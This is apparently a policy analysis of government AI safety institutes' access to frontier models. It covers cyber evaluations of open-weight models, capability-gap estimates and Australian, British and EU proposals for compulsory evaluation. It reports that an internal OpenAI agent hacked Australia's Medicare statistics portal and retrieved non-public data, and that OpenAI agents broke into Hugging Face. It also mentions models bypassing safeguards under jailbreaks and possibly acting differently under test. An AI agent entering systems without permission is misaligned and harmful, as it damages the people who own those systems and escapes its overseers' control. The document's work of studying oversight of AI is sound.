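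CAISI calculates its overall scores by estimating an ability θᵢ for each model *i* and a difficulty δⱼ for each task *j*. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On CAISI's published scale, 400 more points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times better odds (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

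GLM-5.2's safeguards were harder to judge. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build an attack step by step without saying that the purpose was criminal. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored those answers for detail, not accuracy, so the scores don't show whether the model would really help someone make a weapon.

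### The British study of July 2026

To find out how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking, UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways. First, it gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. The easiest 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 called for experts with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

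The institute then tested each model on a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route to the attacker's goal. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route. Each model had ten attempts.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
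| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The institute concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests during 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the best at hacking.

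UK AISI considered the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had only a few networks. When a model got stuck, the testers also couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The study covered only cyber abilities, and the institute warned against drawing conclusions about others. It also didn't claim that open models would match the large jump in ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

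CAISI's measurements don't support Uren's (2026) argument, made in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had caught up with the frontier. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57.

But an open model can be dangerous even if it is less capable than the best closed ones. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best closed models succeed six or seven times out of ten. The institutes still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

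### How far behind an institute would be

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The top score rises by about 14 points a year, so a four-month lag should be about 5 points.

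But when Epoch measured the gap in points directly, it found an average of 8, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. The difference arises partly because Epoch's four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the delay grows to six months, or about 7 points, which is close to the measured gap.

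Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158), which came out more than eight months apart. In late April 2026, an institute that relied on Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model (151.6), would have been testing a model slightly more capable than GPT-5, when customers could already use GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4).

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so an institute with pre-deployment access may see abilities that the index doesn't yet reflect.

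An overall index is also a poor guide to any particular danger. The table shows some of CAISI's results, as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 90 | 96 | 93 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
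| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39 | 32 (estimated) | 71 | 66 |
| Turning browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21 | Not available | 41 | 57 |

Open models appear to have caught up in mathematics but to be far behind in hacking, so a government that looked at only one of these would misjudge them. Averaging the two results would hide the difference. CAISI's formula has the same weakness because it gives each model a single ability score for all tasks. By that score, GPT-5.5 has 14 times better odds of solving a task than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the two are level on the mathematics test.

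An average can also hide a sudden change. Suppose an index is the plain average of 15 tests, and the score on the only test that measures help with biological weapons rises from 10 to 50 per cent with a new model. If the other scores stay the same, the index rises by less than 3 points (40 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.7). A small improvement on every test could raise it by about as much.

The error can go either way. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in hacking, so a defender who relied on the overall figure would have expected two more months to prepare. Epoch has since built a separate cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on that index. An institute worried about pathogens would need a similar measure for biology, because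 it could not work out how long it has from the cyber index or the overall one.

### What tests after release can inform

For many government decisions, this delay doesn't matter much. A ministry that wants a chatbot for a public service will choose among products already on sale, so it can test them first and still reject them all. The most useful test may be one in the local language. In late 2025 CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, about politically sensitive subjects in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. Singapore, where many people speak Mandarin, would have good reason to care about that difference and could discover it without the developer's cooperation.

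Released models are also useful in emergencies. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A defender that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to worry that a foreign government will cut off access during an attack. India's cyber security agency used substitute models for similar reasons while it waited for Mythos.

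Tests of released models can also uncover dangers that nobody had measured. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An institute in Canberra or Delhi could have run the same experiment. The finding gives browser makers a reason to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which is useful even though the model is already public.

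Testing a released model doesn't help a government that wants to influence whether and how a developer releases it. In a UK government announcement, Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the purpose of his country's testing was to find weaknesses and fix them before systems are in wide use. He was promoting his own institute, but the point is sound. If a test after launch shows that a closed model gives too much help with a pathogen, the developer can improve its filters, though people may have had weeks to use the model by then. If the model is open-weight, governments can only use the results to prepare.

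Testing an open-weight model also can't replace testing a newer closed one. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short tasks, but it was trained differently and may behave differently when it meets an obstacle or when a task looks like a test. The result is evidence of which abilities will soon be widely available, but only weak evidence of how the next Claude or GPT model will behave.

Tests of a released model could still influence its developer's later decisions. A company that reads a convincing report of failures in Tamil, for example, may fix them before its next launch. Some companies also release a model in stages, which gives outsiders a short period when test results can affect the remaining stages. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July, when Moonshot could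 still have withheld the weights. They had run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after launching the model, and it delayed them because of cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models didn't yet cover open models. Outsiders' best chance to test an open model may be in the days between its online launch and the release of its weights. An institute with Hindi or Malay tests ready could run them as a paying customer and publish the results before anyone could download the model, although the developer wouldn't have to wait for the results.

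## Australia's planned legal duties and what compulsion can secure

On 10 November 2026, less than a year after announcing a safety institute without statutory powers, the Australian government said it would legally require companies that build frontier models to allow independent evaluation of them. A new regulator would be able to penalise companies that refused. These measures were still only planned in early December.

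### How Australia came back to binding rules

Australia had nearly adopted binding rules before. Two and a half years of consultation produced a proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, with basic duties of fairness, transparency and accountability. According to IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, a critical commentary from July 2026, the government dropped the proposal after Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, who had led the work, as industry minister in May 2025. The National AI Plan relied on existing laws instead.

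The safety institute was supposed to supply the technical knowledge that this approach needed. Lundie (2025), in *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, told businesses to expect regulators to become better able to test individual AI systems themselves. But the institute was still being set up in May 2026, and by late July it had only recently got a general manager.

The government also seemed in no hurry to obtain the newest models for its own use. In May the home affairs department told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The advice was about defending against hackers, not testing models, and it was sensible enough, since many agencies still lacked basics such as timely security updates.

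The following month the US order against Anthropic cut off Australian researchers and companies from the company's newest models. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* called this a decision made "in another country's interests" and urged the government to build up Australia's own AI capability. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a speech announcing an Office of AI and national AI standards. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) described the speech as a significant shift. Parliament appointed a joint select committee on AI on 20 August.

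By then, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, but nobody in the government knew. The breach therefore didn't prompt Australia's return to regulation, though it probably had a strong influence on what the government proposed in November.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. This account comes from a timeline that Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, compiled from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent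 had read patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline.

Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. That afternoon, someone in the responsible minister's office asked Services Australia whether it had involved the institute, and suggested doing so early the next week "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency had not involved the institute, whose general manager, Kate Conroy, contacted the agency's security chief soon afterwards.

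The institute learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI may have been unaware of it for the first 54 days, but then had a record of it for at least 29 days before telling Australia. The remaining nine days passed inside the Australian government. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days, but shortening the first 54 would have required the law to make companies watch their agents more closely as well.

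The institute probably could not have foreseen the danger. There is no public evidence that it had tested an unreleased OpenAI model by September, and none of Australia's published agreements promised it access to one.

Ordinary pre-deployment access might not have prevented the breach, because the model was a prototype in training, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A tester who receives a near-final model a few weeks before launch doesn't see what earlier versions did on the internet during training. Tests of other OpenAI agents might still have shown a tendency to enter systems without permission, which would have been a useful warning to agencies with old websites.

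At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, Information Age reported. At the time, the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than 717,000 Australian dollars a day. The institute's four-year budget of about 30 million dollars would pay for about six weeks of that search. Even if OpenAI handed over every record, the institute couldn't search them all, so a law has to require the company to do the searching.

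OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. Developers can accept this duty fairly easily because their own staff investigate the incident and write the report. Letting outsiders choose what to test is a larger concession. But in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

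### The six duties

The joint select committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new models as a condition of training frontier models in Australia (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, relaying ABC News).

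The government announced its plan four weeks later. Each of the plan's six duties reflects a recommendation in the committee's letter, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman. The table shows what each duty might give the institute and what a bill would still have to settle.

| Proposed duty on frontier AI companies | What the institute might gain | What a bill would have to settle |
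|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment | Evidence about internal models, if the regulator can inspect the controls | Whether officials can inspect, and how often |
| Identify and manage serious risks | The company's own risk assessments | What counts as a serious risk |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Possibly a model to test | Who evaluates, which version, when and how deeply |
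| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | Early news of a breach | What counts as an incident, and the deadline |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | A public statement against which to compare test results | How much detail to require |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Requirements that can change as models do | Who writes the updates |

The duty to allow independent evaluation comes closest to a right of access, but the announced wording doesn't require tests before release or name the institute as the evaluator. A developer could hire a private auditor to test the finished product, with its safeguards on, a month after launch, and claim that it had allowed independent evaluation. To guarantee the access Britain's institute has received by consent, the bill would have to specify the model version, the number of days for testing, and access with the safeguards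 off.

The new regulator would enforce the duties, and the institute would provide technical expertise. This division could help the institute keep its working relationships with developers, because a different body would impose the fines. But if a company refused to give the institute access to a model, the institute would have to persuade the regulator to act, perhaps only days before the launch.

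Ministers promised "significant penalties" without giving amounts. On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach. The review also proposed criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and an offence for companies that create a model and don't take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

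None of this is law. The government was still writing the legislation on 10 November and published no draft with its announcement. It had earlier aimed to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, but by late November Information Age expected the legislation in 2027. The duties have no start date yet, and "frontier AI company" has no definition. A threshold based on computing power, for example, might include different companies from one based on revenue or model capabilities.

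### Evaluators with "employee-like access"

Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee made 46 recommendations in its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*. For independent evaluation, it says the committee envisages evaluators embedded in a lab with "employee-like access" to the lab's systems and activities.

An ordinary outside test starts when the company hands over a model. An embedded evaluator would work among the company's staff and could follow a model during training. At OpenAI, an embedded evaluator might have come across the record of the Medicare breach in August and asked whether anyone had told Australia. The evaluator might also have heard about a worrying version the company abandoned, or a test it decided not to run.

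But the phrase "employee-like" needs a definition, because an engineer who works on one model may have no access to another team's model, and a company could technically comply by giving evaluators only a junior employee's access. Evaluators who spend a year with the same colleagues may also become reluctant to criticise them, so a law would probably have to limit how long each evaluator stays.

The leading labs train their models outside Australia. The committee suggests such labs could meet the same requirements through the network of safety institutes and related organisations. If British evaluators were already inside Anthropic, for instance, Australia could accept their findings rather than send its own people, and Anthropic would deal with one team instead of several.

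This would require the network to take on a new kind of work, since its members aren't known to have used it to share unreleased models. British evaluators would also need permission to tell the Australian regulator what they had seen. If they could report only that a lab had passed, Australia couldn't check the judgement and might learn nothing about a danger that mattered more there than in Britain.

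The committee again recommended that Australian agencies get early access to models trained in Australia. Security agencies want frontier companies to train locally because they expect it to give the government "access and influence". But a company can avoid the early-access condition by training elsewhere, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that Australia would have to change its copyright laws to encourage local training. Authors and other rights holders oppose such a change. The government may therefore have to choose between better access for its security agencies and the copyright protection that creators want, unless it can find a payment scheme that AI companies and rights holders both accept.

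The committee also tried to address the worry that legal duties make companies less frank. It recommended extending "limited-use protections", which stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of certain information it has given the authorities. Suppose OpenAI had told the Australian Signals Directorate how its agent got into the Medicare portal. The regulator couldn't have used that explanation to fine OpenAI, but it could have fined the company on evidence from its own investigation. The protection would do more harm than good if it also excused late reports. A bill could avoid this by protecting what a company discloses while still penalising a missed deadline.

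### What the European Union can demand

The European Union already has a power of the kind Australia is considering. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested from the company isn't enough to show whether the company is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

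The European Commission, to which the office belongs, can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A company that doesn't provide access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

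These powers are mainly useful after release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. On a plain reading, the AI Office can demand deep access to a model that Europeans can already use but has a much weaker claim to one still in development. It may know that such a model is coming, because a company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's criteria for systemic risk. If Australia copied Article 92 word for word, it would get a strong power to investigate released models but perhaps no pre-deployment access.

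The Commission has been able to enforce these powers only since 2 August 2026, so the case for Article 92 rests more on its text than on how it has been used. The EU's cyber security agency reportedly still lacked access to Mythos 5.1 in September, but that didn't test Article 92, because the agency is separate from the AI Office and can't use the power. The AI Office would also have struggled to argue that a model offered only to American organisations was on the European market.

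### The argument for a British law

Britain has obtained more voluntary access to AI models than any other country in Australia's position, but a House of Commons committee concluded in November that voluntary access was no longer enough. The committee had opened its inquiry in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, and then put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

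The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, and the second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. According to the committee, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will get access to new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

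Access doesn't resolve disagreements about safety. Suppose Britain's institute has access to a model for three weeks, concludes that its safeguards are too weak, and tells the developer. The developer could disagree and launch on schedule, and the institute couldn't stop it. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but they set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

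The committee therefore wants a regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a launch, and suspend a service. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, which would address the problem of companies altering products after outsiders have tested them. The committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session.

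Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view in September. It pointed out that regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a dangerous one, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It proposed a statutory body with authority to do both. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that a single body for every sector may lack specialist knowledge of how each uses AI. The objection is reasonable when applied to supervising hospitals and law firms together, but weaker for testing frontier models, because every sector uses the same few models.

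Both committees show that voluntary access leaves Britain with no remedy when a company refuses. It is less clear that a statute would have secured the models Britain missed in September. The business committee notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms, which are outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". It wants ministers to pursue cooperation on model access when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but without delaying a law at home.

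### Companies that stay out of the market

Australian ministers said the duties would apply to frontier AI companies that "wish to operate in Australia", according to iTnews. If the law covered only models on sale there, it would miss restricted models such as Mythos 5.1. It would also miss prototypes never offered to the Australian public, like the OpenAI one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

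The remedy is to attach the duty to the company instead of the product. A company that sold any frontier model in Australia would have to allow evaluation of all its frontier models, including internal ones above a certain level of ability. The ministers' wording allows for this because it refers to companies and covers all stages of development. A developer with no sales, staff or property in Australia would still be very hard to punish. That could include a foreign lab that only puts an open-weight model online, although the institute could download and test that model without permission.

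A developer might also decide that a small market isn't worth the trouble. Suppose it earns 50 billion dollars a year, 2 per cent of it in Australia, and Australian law gives evaluators 20 working days with each new model before launch. If the developer postponed its worldwide launch by those four weeks, about 3.8 billion dollars of sales would fall within the delay. If it postponed only the Australian launch, the figure would be about 77 million. Both figures overstate the loss, because most customers would keep paying for the older model during the delay.

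On these numbers, the developer would probably launch late in Australia but wouldn't give up a billion dollars a year by leaving. Evaluators would get the model before Australians could use it but after Americans could. They could keep a dangerous product out of Australian schools or hospitals, but would be too late to stop a criminal in another country from using it against an Australian bank.

Australia could raise the cost of delay by acting with other countries. If countries that together provided 30 per cent of the developer's sales accepted the same test, a late launch in all of them would affect about 1.15 billion dollars of sales. The developer would then have a much stronger reason to hand over the model early enough for a simultaneous launch. The committee's proposal to use the network is a step towards such cooperation, as is the promise by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham,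 to have the AI Security Institute publish new international standards for discussion in the G20 (10 Downing Street). Australia also has some leverage because companies want its land and power for data centres, including a very large one near Sydney in which OpenAI is involved. But the government wants that investment too, so a threat to obstruct it might not be believable.

Developers may also tolerate delays better than these sums suggest. On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic would postpone the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A company may resent an imposed delay more than one it chooses, but fitting in a four-week test is clearly possible.

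### When the home state forbids disclosure

An Australian law can't override an American one. If the US government banned an American company from showing a model to foreigners, and Australia threatened to fine the company for refusing, it would almost certainly obey the US government. Australia could ban the model from sale, but the US order would already have kept it out of the country. Compulsion therefore fails when a company's home government issues such an order, as the United States did in June.

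A law would be more useful against informal pressure. In September, the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold models from Britain, and press reports mentioned no legal order. A company legally required to let Britain test its models could have replied that it needed a formal order to justify breaking British law. The White House might have issued one, but it would have had to find a legal basis and probably defend the decision to an ally. British ministers would also have known exactly what to negotiate about. Without such a legal duty, the company could avoid a dispute with its own government by staying silent.

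Australia might also accept tests that American officials ran in the United States, so that no foreigner would need access to the model. This would satisfy a White House that wanted to keep the model in the country. But Australia would then depend on an institute whose official aims include advocating for US interests, and on the US government's willingness to share unfavourable findings about an American product. Training the model in Australia wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the US government could still put pressure on the American parent company.

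### Who would do the testing

A right to demand a model is of little use to a government without people who know how to test it. The British business committee says the government can't manage AI safety unless it brings together the right skills. Australia's institute has about 7.5 million Australian dollars a year, or roughly 5.2 million US dollars at the exchange rate in Information Age's report. The American institute gets about 10 million US dollars a year, which the Associated Press puts at one-eighth of the British institute's budget. By that comparison, the British institute's budget is about 15 times that of Australia's.

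With a budget of that size, Australia's institute couldn't thoroughly test every new frontier model even if the law gave it access to all of them on time. The final report recommends more funding, and a bill could also make the companies pay. Australia's banking regulator already recovers most of its costs through levies on the firms it supervises. The institute could then hire private evaluators for specialised work, while its own staff decided what to test and judged the results. It would still need a few people skilled enough to notice when a contractor's test was too easy, and AI companies would offer them much higher salaries.

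The staff shortage is a reason to limit the duty at first, perhaps to the few most capable models each year, but not to delay the law until the institute is fully staffed. Experienced testers have more reason to join an institute that is certain to receive models, and a treasury has more reason to fund one with legal responsibilities.
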